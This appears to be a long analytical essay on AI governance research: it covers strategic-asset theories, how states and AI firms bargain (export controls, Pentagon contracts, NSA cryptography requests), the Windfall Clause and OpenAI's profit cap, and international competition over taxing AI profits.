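The best choice for one of these purposes may be bad for another. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill, then head of the British navy, had to choose between faster ships that burned imported oil and slower ones that burned British coal. Ding and Dafoe see a similar trade-off in export controls on chipmaking machines. American firms had about half of the world market, which gave the US government a way to hold China back. But those firms need worldwide sales to stay ahead, and their European and Japanese competitors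 could pick up the Chinese customers they lost. The United States reduced this problem in 2023 by persuading the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own exports, though Chinese machine makers still faced fewer foreign competitors at home.

Ding and Dafoe illustrate the framework with examples from the 1980s, when Americans feared Japan. Officials limited imports of machine tools in general, even though several countries made the standard types. Military planners overlooked Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fiber that American missiles and rockets needed, until the company announced in 1988 that it was closing. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that such examples do not prove their theory. They knew how each case turned out before they applied the formula. Its factors also have no units, so two officials could score the same technology very differently.

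They consider the infrastructure logic the most important for AI and think dependency gets too much attention. If so, a government gains more from helping hospitals, factories and its own agencies use AI than from denying chips to a rival. Open-weight models support this view. An American company can start building on a Chinese model the day it is released, so much of the benefit goes abroad. Under the formula, this makes the model less strategic, but not the chips it runs on.

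### Closing, control and securitization

In 2018 most basic AI research was public. Dafoe suggests in section 6.2 that this could change if people came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous, or as a military or even an economic asset. Closing research means restricting access to results, code or computing power. State control means a government decides what researchers and firms may do, and securitization means treating their work as a matter of national security. Companies can also close research without government involvement, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it withheld the size and training details of GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety.

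Dafoe asks at what point the state should step in, what legal tools it has, and how likely securitization is before AI becomes transformative. He asks how companies and researchers would respond, and what can be learned from earlier attempts to close off a technology. One argument he offers for secrecy is that if a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, the leader should arguably stop its methods from spreading. But secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to find faults in a powerful system, or to notice that its owner planned to misuse it. There are options between full secrecy and full openness, and *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation listed among GovAI's research, examines occasions when AI researchers tried new ways of sharing their work because they feared it could do harm.

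The state's possible relations with a firm run from distant to close:

| Relation | What the state does | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Sets general rules and lets firms decide what to make | US safety standards for cars from the late 1960s |
| Customer | Influences products through its orders | NASA and the US Air Force, which bought most of the first integrated circuits |
| Gatekeeper | Decides who may buy a product or see research | US export licenses for encryption in the 1990s |
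| Shareholder | Owns part of a firm | Britain's purchase of a majority of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company in 1914 |
| Commander | Tells private firms what to produce | US carmakers, which switched to tanks and aircraft in 1942 |
| Owner | Runs the firm itself | Rolls-Royce, the jet engine maker that Britain nationalized in 1971 |

A government can occupy several of these positions at once. Britain bought into Anglo-Persian to secure oil for Churchill's ships, becoming its main shareholder and a major customer. Ownership does not always bring more control than regulation. The British government promised not to interfere in the company's ordinary business, while a regulator can keep a product off the market. Some members of the US Congress want the government to have that power over AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes one bill that would require companies to get approval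 before releasing an advanced model, and a draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

### Leung's model

In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), Jade Leung looked for a pattern in how states, firms and researchers bargain over technologies that have broad economic uses and matter to national security. States want growth, military leadership and protection from risks, firms want profit, and researchers want to pursue their work. Each group's power depends on who pays for research, who can innovate, what the law allows and what worries the public.

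In her model, researchers make the early breakthroughs, often with public money. Firms then take over the funding, hire the researchers and sell worldwide, while the state becomes one customer among many. Eventually a foreign rival or public alarm gives the state a reason to reassert itself, mainly through legislation. Firms face conflicting demands from the government, the public and their own employees, and researchers lose influence because they depend on others for money.

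Leung compared this model with the history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in America, and found that it broadly fit. In one deviation that is important for AI, the state kept more control where the industry relied on it as a customer, as in aerospace. All her cases come from the United States, and the model leaves out bargaining between countries, so it offers little guidance on Europe or China.

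She predicted that the US government would use tools such as export controls to constrain AI firms, that some firms would work with the military while others refused, and that researchers would lose influence. She deliberately limited her predictions to what history made likely. She wrote that AI might be an exception, for example if it made a single company unprecedentedly rich and powerful.

### Chip exports and a stake in Intel

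In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Leung had expected export controls to work poorly on software, as they had on encryption, and officials have mostly targeted hardware. In January 2025, the Biden administration also tried to control exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May, before companies had to comply.

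Leung did not predict that the US government would charge for exceptions to its export controls. In April 2025 it began requiring a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In August it agreed to grant licenses in return for 15% of the revenue from China, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for 25%. A payment doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese military, so the policy is hard to defend as a way of exploiting China's dependency. It makes more sense under the cumulative logic, because Nvidia keeps its revenue and Chinese developers keep building on American chips.

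The government also became a shareholder in Intel. In *Intel and Trump Administration Reach Historic Agreement* (2025), the company announced that the United States would buy a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion, using money from grants it had already awarded to Intel. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, but it can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. The deal leaves Intel's managers free to run the daily business but discourages them from selling the factories that would reduce American dependence on Taiwan. It also gives officials a financial reason to favor Intel, even where another manufacturer would serve the country better.

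### Military use and the influence of researchers

In 2018 Google employees discovered that their company was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage through Project Maven. Over 4,000 of them signed a letter of protest, about a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) credits such successes to a shared culture and to bargaining power, since companies were competing for scarce AI specialists. Leung thought these successes might be anomalies. Amazon and Microsoft had kept selling to the government despite similar protests, and the defense company Anduril had begun working on Maven.

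Later events mostly support Leung. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. By July, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all had Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. The protests changed Maven's suppliers but did not stop the project. In the 2026 war on Iran, Palantir's Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). AI specialists have become more expensive since 2018, so scarcity alone does not seem to give them a say over military work. Belfield also lists commitment to collective action among the conditions for success, and researchers who fear Chinese military AI may not want to protest.

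Leung was less accurate about the firms. She expected well-known companies to be the most likely to refuse, leaving the work to less visible contractors. Instead, the best-known labs all agreed to sell, and the conflict was about the terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and to invoke a law that can force firms to produce for national defense. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei refused to give way and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

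The Pentagon applied the label, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the military, although hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. In March 2026 a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures against Anthropic, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

The dispute qualifies Leung's finding about the state as a customer, because a government that buys little from a firm can still put pressure on it through the firm's other customers. Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $14 billion, so it could afford to lose a $200 million contract. The label was a much bigger threat because it could make defense contractors stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

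### Cryptography in 1977 and 2026

Until the 1970s, nearly all American research on codes took place inside the government. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a method that let strangers communicate securely, and the National Security Agency (NSA) began trying to limit public research. According to Leung, the agency told Fred Weingarten of the National Science Foundation in 1977 that federal law gave it exclusive control over such work. Weingarten challenged this, and the NSA settled for reviewing the foundation's grant proposals. That July, an NSA employee warned a conference's organizers that papers on encryption might break the law. The conference went ahead, and several universities backed their speakers.

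In December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) of 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

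In both years the agency asked for more than it got, and the other side accepted a milder restriction. The NSA worried in 1977 that strong codes would stop it from reading foreign messages, whereas the worry in 2026 is that AI will break codes on which everyone relies, including the US government. The companies and the agency therefore have more reason to cooperate in 2026. But the NSA intercepts communications as well as protecting them, and a secret weakness is useful for interception only while nobody repairs it, which is a reason not to let the agency decide alone who may know about it.

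A pause would also bind only the companies that accept it. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favored careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Chinese open-weight models make that argument stronger than it would have been in 1977, when few people outside government worked on codes.

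### From theories of bargaining to policy analysis

GovAI did most of its theoretical work on states and firms between 2018 and 2021. Its website lists *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* among its research, along with the strategic assets paper. Leung, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Dafoe weighed the costs and benefits of restricting AI exports in *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (2019). In *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe looked for precedents in American history. The question matters to any government that thinks its largest AI firms are too powerful but also too useful to break up. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop its case against the telephone company AT&T because the armed forces relied on it. The department continued the case, and AT&T agreed to a breakup the following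 year.

The recent studies address more specific questions. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists work on promoting American AI exports and a comparison of the cost of building and running a 100-megawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and in the United States. The total costs were about the same. The researchers call this estimate provisional because nobody had yet built a data center of that size in the UAE, and they left out how long it takes to connect one to the power grid. If they are right, lower costs do not explain why American companies want to build there.

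That result bears on Dafoe's question about which parts of the industry a country without leading labs can attract. It would also help an official deciding whether to allow chip exports to the Gulf. It does not show how such projects change bargaining power. An American company with billions of dollars of equipment in Abu Dhabi has a reason to keep the government there happy, while the UAE comes to depend on American chips and on Washington's permission to buy them.

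Until about 2021, GovAI studied the relations between states and firms roughly as broadly as Dafoe had proposed, and its work on them has since narrowed. Others have studied market power, including the British and American competition authorities, which have examined the ties between AI developers and the large cloud companies. Most of Leung's predictions have held up well, so GovAI did not move away from theory because the theory had failed. A likelier reason is that GovAI reports a growing number of requests for advice from governments and AI companies, which usually have a particular decision to make. The theorists also left. Dafoe went to Google DeepMind, Leung went to the British government's AI Security Institute, and Ding continued his work at George Washington University on how technologies spread. The Intel stake, the dispute with Anthropic and the NSA's request would all be useful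 for revising Leung's model, but GovAI's recent research has moved away from such questions.

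## Advance promises by AI firms to share profits

A company that has already grown rich from AI has little reason to give any of the money away. In his opening remarks on ideal governance, Dafoe suggests that people may find it easier to agree in advance on how to share the wealth. He briefly gives three reasons: people discount the future, extra wealth matters less to those who already have a lot, and nobody yet knows who will own the wealth. He claims only that such commitments "may be possible today".

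### Why agree before anyone has won

Suppose two firms each have an even chance of winning a prize of 100, and the loser gets nothing. Each values wealth at its square root, so 100 is worth 10 to it and 50 is worth about 7.1. Without a deal, each firm expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If they agree to split the prize equally, each is sure of 7.1, so both should sign. Once one firm has won, however, it would rather keep the whole prize, worth 10, than give up half and keep 7.1, so the deal is useful only if the winner can't get out of it.

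The leading firm may reject an equal split even before the race ends. A firm with an 80% chance of winning expects 8 without a deal, so it would refuse the 7.1 it would get from an equal split. It would still accept an 80–20 split, which gives it about 8.9 and gives its rival about 4.5 instead of 2. Some bargain is possible as long as there is any doubt about the winner, but the weaker firm gets less from it. A country with no AI companies has no chance of winning and so has nothing to offer in exchange, which was already the position of most of the world in 2018.

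The point about extra wealth applies better to people and countries than to companies. Someone whose pension fund owns shares in two rival firms gets the same return whichever wins, so a deal between them does nothing for her. Discounting favors a deal mainly when signing brings some benefit soon, such as a better reputation. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a promise to pay 100 in 40 years costs a firm only about 2 today, but the same promise from a rival is worth equally little.

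### The Windfall Clause

The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Windfall Clause* credits Bostrom with the idea of turning this argument into a contract. GovAI worked out the details. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI firms make a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large future profits. Dafoe, Garfinkel and Leung were among the co-authors, and OpenAI was among the funders.

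Unlike the deal between the two firms, the clause sends the money to humanity at large rather than to the losing firm. A signatory gives up money if it wins and gets almost nothing if it loses. The public receives nearly all of the insurance, so the firm needs some other reason to sign.

A shorter version of the proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), defines a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. A court would struggle to apply that definition. The 2020 report instead suggests a threshold of annual pre-tax profits equal to at least 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. This threshold rises if AI makes the whole economy grow.

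The payments work like income tax brackets. The authors offer this schedule as an illustration:

| Part of the firm's annual profits, as a share of world output | Share the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a firm makes $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It gives away nothing from the first $268 billion, about $24 billion from the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion from the remaining $2.3 trillion. In total, it gives away about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profits. On the same schedule, a firm whose profits equaled 10% of world output would give away 18% of them, and a firm whose profits equaled 20% would give away 34%.

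The small payments in the second bracket let everyone practice while little is at stake. They also make it harder for a firm to argue later that it never meant the promise to be binding. In 2020 Saudi Aramco was the only company in that bracket, while Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output. Apple has since entered it. It earned about $133 billion before tax in its 2025 financial year, when world output was roughly $117 trillion, so it would have owed around $150 million. It would need almost nine times that profit to reach the 20% bracket.

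### Whether a US corporation may sign

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors may give to charity if they reasonably believe it benefits the company. Courts there also expect gifts to be reasonable in size, and use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts as a guide. That limit was 10% of taxable income when the paper was written, and a company with a large enough windfall would owe more than that under its promise.

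O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge a firm's promise to share profits by its expected cost on the day the directors make it. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year, and nobody in 2005 could have known that he would make more than $5.3 billion from the options before tax.

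They estimate that a firm with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onward faces an expected cost of about $650 million, discounted at 10% a year. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Their method is slightly off because they multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method is to divide by 1.1, which gives about $1.1 billion, an amount a large company could also afford.

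The result depends far more on the 1% probability. If directors in 2026 saw a 10% chance of owing the same amount every year from 2035, the promise would cost about $230 billion in today's money. A court could hardly treat that as ordinary corporate charity. The legal case is therefore strongest for firms that are unlikely to pay, and it weakens as a windfall comes closer. "The Windfall Clause" calls the project time-sensitive.

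If a firm did sign early, its shareholders would have trouble undoing the promise. Under the cited Delaware cases, shareholders normally have three years from the signing to sue, and later payments do not restart that period. Courts are also reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of an innocent third party, such as a charity that expects the money.

### Who would distribute the money

The report sketches three possible recipients, which it calls distributors.

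| Distributor | Who would run it | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund | Experts in fields such as public health and economics | Projects that do the most good per dollar |
| Windfall Trust | Trustees with a legal duty to the beneficiaries | Everyone alive, or every adult, equally |
| AI for Good Fund | An oversight body that could include governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives | Teams using AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals |

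The Windfall Trust is the easiest option to explain to voters, but it would pay each person very little. If 10 billion people shared $488 billion, each would get about $49 a year. That would help a family in extreme poverty but do little for an accountant in Chicago who had lost her job to AI. To pay everyone $1,000 a year under the illustrative schedule, a firm would need profits of about 14% of world output. The expert fund could concentrate the money where it helps most. The charity evaluator GiveWell has found that some health programs do more good per dollar than giving people cash.

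Any of the three would control enormous sums. The proposed safeguards for the expert fund are to recruit managers from different countries, require several of them to approve each grant, and give an outside organization the right to sue them. Usually only a state attorney general can sue the managers of an American charity for misusing its funds, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so.

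### Objections and replies

A firm that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would look for ways to avoid paying, such as moving the profits to a subsidiary or paying them out as dividends. O'Keefe and colleagues propose binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries. A company must allow for its debts before it pays dividends, so a binding obligation to the distributor would come first. Selling the AI to a firm that had not signed should not help the seller avoid payment, because the sale price would count as profit.

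That last reply assumes that the price reflects what the AI will eventually earn. John Bridge, then a law student, examined the problem under English law in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*. If a firm sold its technology before anyone could prove its value, a judge might dismiss the lost windfall as "remote speculation" and award little in damages. The court also would not undo a sale to a buyer who had acted in good faith.

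Breaking the promise could therefore be cheaper than keeping it. Suppose a firm owes 100. If it refuses to pay, it spends 5 on lawyers and has a 60% chance of losing in court and having to pay the 100 anyway, so its expected cost is 65. Bridge suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages, or promising shares instead of cash, since courts are more willing to make a company hand over something unique. He doesn't consider any of his remedies foolproof.

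Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, worried more broadly that a firm could outspend the clause's drafters on lawyers. In a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he argued that a firm making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for one year, while the drafters might have $10 million. He doubted that any court case had ever been so lopsided. The $10 trillion figure is too high for the illustrative schedule, under which such a firm would owe about $2 trillion if world output were near its present level. The firm could still outspend any charity, although extra lawyers help less once it has hired the best ones.

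A firm that rich might also threaten judges or bribe lawmakers to avoid paying. The authors suggest giving the distributor a stake in the firm, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that the firm could use in court. They admit that no contract can guarantee the rule of law. The firm could also press the distributor to renegotiate. For example, a charity facing ten years of lawsuits might accept a quarter of what it was owed.

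It is also unclear why a firm would sign. "The Windfall Clause" argues that a signatory would gain goodwill among customers, employees and governments long before it had to pay anything. It cites a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. Expecting similar savings on AI researchers seems optimistic, because companies have since tried to recruit them with enormous pay packages. Investors may also prefer a competitor that has promised nothing. To address this, the paper proposes letting signatories issue new shares whose claim on profits ranks ahead of the distributor's, but that leaves less for the distributor.

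Governments might take a firm's profits even if it had promised to share them. The report *The Windfall Clause* argues that a signatory would be safer, because a government would have less reason to seize it and other countries would object to losing their part. The report also describes a discouraging precedent from 1946, when a Belgian mining company that had made a fortune from uranium in the Congo offered the colonial government money for social welfare, hoping to avoid criticism and nationalization. The governor refused because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. Signing a Windfall Clause might draw the same attention, and a private contract cannot stop a state from taxing or nationalizing a company.

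Many people would object to a company and a charity controlling so much money in place of an elected government. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxes are often more legitimate, and would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause. But they doubt that such a tax is politically possible soon, and they expect a national tax to benefit mostly the citizens of the country that collects it. They also concede that the clause would leave the firm in control of its AI, so it would do little about the political power that comes with it. They are "not very confident" that firms should adopt the clause.

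### A model of when firms would join

Safety could give firms a stronger reason to sign a windfall clause than reputation does. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an existing model of an AI race. Each firm in the model decides how much speed to sacrifice for safety. The fastest firm wins, but if its AI is unsafe, a disaster may destroy everyone's gains.

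In the model, how recklessly the firms race depends on their enmity, which is how much each would mind losing. At 0, a firm is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If the firms know one another's abilities, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 100%. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance is 40%.

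A Windfall Clause reduces enmity because part of the winner's profits goes to causes that the loser also values. If firms pledge a share *τ* of the prize and value each donated dollar at *v*, enmity falls from *e* to

*e*(1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τ* + *τv*).

Suppose both firms value a donated dollar at 80 cents, and winning safely without a clause is worth 1. The expected value to each firm then depends on the pledge as follows:

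| Share pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Value to the winner | Value to the loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Even the winner gains from giving away most of the prize, because it is much more likely to survive to enjoy the rest. A firm that knows it is ahead would like to cut a 100% pledge to 65%, but would still prefer the full pledge to none. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to abandon the clause partway through a race. They also find that firms are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous, for example because it has more competitors. A firm gains nothing from joining, however, if its lead is already large enough for it to be completely safe.

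The clause in the model takes effect only if every competitor signs. This means no firm has to worry about being the only one to give up its profits, but any single firm can block the agreement. In 2026 the agreement would need signatures from American and Chinese companies, whose governments consider each other rivals.

The model's results also depend on firms caring about the causes they fund. In its standard two-firm case, firms that sign before they know who is ahead will accept a 100% pledge only if they value a donated dollar at 60 cents or more. A founder might value donations that highly, but most shareholders probably would not. If the firms place no value on donations, the clause makes the race no safer and only costs the winner money.

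The model also stops before the winner has to pay. In the example, a winner that pledged 65% and avoided disaster could raise its value from 0.87 to 1 by breaking its promise. If its rivals expected this, they would have no reason to race more carefully. Bova and colleagues call this the largest concern about credibility. They reply that firms have a powerful incentive to find ways to bind themselves, but they do not model how firms would do so.

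### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI came closest to making such a promise. It began as a nonprofit, but in March 2019 it announced a new "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn only a limited return (OpenAI 2019). The nonprofit controlled the company and would own any returns above the limit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The company expected to set lower caps for later investors.

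Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, OpenAI negotiated the caps with each investor, and its chief executive Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits". The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would double about every four years, so a patient investor might never reach it.

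OpenAI removed the cap on what its investors can earn in October 2025 and is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Taylor (2025), the chair of its board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit would stay in control under a new name, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received shares worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the company, and would get more if the company reached a certain valuation. Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's stake at 27%, worth around $135 billion.

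Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* quotes a letter from that May in which Altman argued that the cap had made sense when a single AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did. This gives some reason to remove the later investors' low caps, which might have limited their returns even in an ordinary success. It gives less reason to remove the 100-fold cap. If no company dominates, a cap that high will seldom reduce investors' returns, so removing it matters mostly if one does.

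The new arrangement gives the nonprofit more than the old one if OpenAI does moderately well and less if it does extraordinarily well. Suppose the old caps had allowed investors and employees to receive $1 trillion in total. If the company returned $500 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but a 26% stake would bring it $130 billion. If the company returned $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, while the stake would bring it $2.6 trillion. It would receive the same amount under both arrangements if the company returned about $1.35 trillion. These figures are invented and leave out the extra shares, but they show that the nonprofit gave up the most in the case for which GovAI designed the Windfall Clause.

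The cap was also easier to remove than a Windfall Clause would have been. The nonprofit was entitled to the excess profits, but its board also controlled the company and could agree to different terms. The attorneys general of Delaware and California let the restructuring go ahead after negotiating conditions. The public, which the nonprofit existed to benefit, took no part in the negotiations. An outside organization with a contractual right to sue, as *The Windfall Clause* suggested for its expert fund, could at least have forced a court to consider whether the exchange was fair.

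In December 2026, the New York Times described the OpenAI Foundation as the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025, and gave about $41 million in grants that year. Most of that year had passed before the restructuring, so the grants are a weak guide to its future giving. For comparison, American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion.

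Almost all of this wealth depends on OpenAI's share price. The company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but had not decided when to list, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. A listing would make it easier for the foundation to sell shares to fund grants. But the foundation's power over the company depends partly on those shares, so it may be slow to sell.

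### Pledges by founders and the Windfall Trust

No leading AI developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. The nearest equivalents are personal promises. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In 2024, Altman signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to donate at least half of their fortunes.

Such pledges can involve as much money as the clause. If a company's founders own 12% of it and donate 80% of their stake, they give away nearly 10% of the company, which is about the share of annual profits that the firm in the 2060 example would donate. But the Giving Pledge is not legally binding, and donors generally choose their own causes. A founder's pledge also does not commit the other shareholders, who own most of the company.

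There is now a nonprofit called the Windfall Trust, which studies how to share the gains from AI and has published an atlas of policy options. It shares the aims of the trust in the 2020 report but has no windfall to distribute and does not make payments to everyone on Earth.

GovAI thoroughly developed the part of Dafoe's suggestion that concerns firms, producing a definition, a payment schedule and a legal analysis. Bova and colleagues added a theory of when firms would agree. Companies did not take up the proposal when a windfall seemed remote and a promise would have cost them little. Signing would cost the leading developers much more in 2026, although none can yet be sure of winning.

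## Taxes, public funds and transfers between countries

A government can tax a company's profits without its consent, but the company may be able to move abroad. In section 5 of the agenda, Dafoe worries that firms might do this to avoid paying for redistribution and retraining. He calls this "AI capital flight". Countries could then compete to tax them as little as possible. He asks whether governments could negotiate and enforce a global tax system to prevent this, or whether AI assets are too "territorially rooted" to move. In section 4.2 he warns that countries might cut welfare as well as taxes. He limits that warning to "slow scenarios", in which other forms of transformative AI are still decades away, presumably because such competition would take a long time to do serious damage.

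### A race between two treasuries

In a simple example, two countries each host an AI firm with profits of 100. Each country can tax profits at 25% or 15%, and both firms go wherever the tax is lower. The table shows how much tax a country collects.

| | The other country taxes at 25% | The other country taxes at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| This country taxes at 25% | 25 | 0 |
| This country taxes at 15% | 30 | 15 |

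Each country collects more at 15%, whatever the other does, so both end up with 15 when they could have had 25. The cuts could continue, because a country that then went from 15% to 10% would attract both firms and collect 20.

The result changes if only part of the profits can move. Let *m* be the share that moves to the country with the lower rate. A country that undercuts its neighbor collects 15(1 + *m*), which exceeds 25 only if *m* is more than two-thirds. A country that stays at 25% after its neighbor cuts collects 25(1 − *m*), which exceeds 15 only if *m* is below 40%. So whatever its neighbor does, each country does best to stay at 25% if *m* is below 40% and to cut if *m* is above two-thirds. In between, each does best by matching the other's rate, so a promise to stay at 25% would hold without enforcement. Real governments can also make smaller cuts, which lose less revenue but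 attract fewer firms.

Dafoe presents a global tax system and rooted assets as two separate solutions. They work together when assets are partly rooted, because this makes a tax agreement much easier to keep.

### What can move

A company can choose where to build a data center but can't move it afterward. Virginia exempts data center equipment from sales tax, which cost the state $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. In 2019 the legislature's auditors estimated that about 90% of the investment receiving the exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. Neighboring states with similar power supplies and network connections are close substitutes, so they have a strong incentive to undercut one another.

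Electricity can matter more than tax when companies choose which country to build a data center in. Ireland taxes companies lightly, but by 2024 data centers used 22% of its metered electricity, and the grid operator had largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. A tax break could still decide the location where other costs are about equal, as GovAI found for the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Even a finished data center ties its owner to a country only temporarily. Its chips account for much of the cost and age within several years, so an owner who dislikes a new tax can decline to replace them.

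A company can move its profits to a low-tax country more easily than its buildings. It can transfer ownership of a model to a subsidiary there and charge its other subsidiaries for using it, while the engineers and chips stay where they were. Ireland's measured economy grew by about a quarter in 2015, largely because a few multinationals had moved intellectual property and other assets there. Customers hardly move at all, so a tax on what Germans spend on AI raises the same amount wherever the seller is based.

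### The global minimum tax

In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. If a group makes a profit of €100 in a country that taxes it at 5%, it owes another €10. That country can collect the €10 through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and failing that, other countries where the group operates. A tax haven therefore gains little by charging less than 15%, because another country can collect the difference.

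In the two-country game, this rule would stop the tax cuts at 15% but would not return either country's rate to 25%. Countries could also still compete for real investment, because the calculation exempts profits equal to a percentage of a company's payroll and physical assets in the country. That percentage is gradually falling to 5%. At 5%, a data center worth $10 billion would exempt $500 million of profit a year, which could save its owner $75 million a year in a country with no profit tax.

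Governments widened this opening in January 2026. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that hosts the negotiations, announced that 147 countries and jurisdictions had agreed to treat tax incentives for real activity more favorably as part of a wider package. According to the law firm Weil, part of this treatment depends on a company's tangible assets in a country, excluding land. Data centers consist largely of such assets, so governments may find it easier to offer them tax breaks.

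The same package exempts American multinationals from much of the system. From 2026, neither their home country nor third countries collect the top-up tax under the global rules, though the companies still owe any domestic top-up tax where they operate (EY 2026). The exemption carries out a G7 agreement of June 2025, and its official justification is that US law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough (Mayer Brown 2026). The threat of retaliation may have mattered as much as that argument. Congress had been considering a retaliatory tax, Section 899, which Grant Thornton describes as part of the background.

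Most leading AI developers outside China are American, so the exemption covers many of the firms Dafoe had in mind. If one of them books profits in a tax haven without a domestic top-up tax, only American law sets a minimum tax. That law lets a company average its foreign taxes, so high taxes in Germany can offset low taxes elsewhere. Countries have shown they can negotiate a global tax, but they have yet to show they can enforce it when the leading firms' home government objects.

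Tax havens have gained from the agreement so far. Guernsey's treasury lead told the Financial Times that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax, according to *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026). Ireland expects its top-up tax to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to the Irish Times article *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost* (2026). The 2027 figure is more than €900 per resident. Companies may have stayed because they are well established there, or because the agreement left them few cheaper places to go. Speck also quotes the tax lawyer Andrew Leahey, who proposes judging the agreement by whether multinationals pay more tax overall and have less reason to shift profits, rather than by the havens' revenue.

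### Taxing an economy with less work

A tax that companies can't escape may still be the wrong one if AI shifts income from labor to capital. If labor receives 60% of national income, a 30% tax on wages collects 18% of national income. If the labor share falls to 40%, the same tax collects 12%. Recovering the lost 6% of national income from capital would require an extra 10% tax on all capital income.

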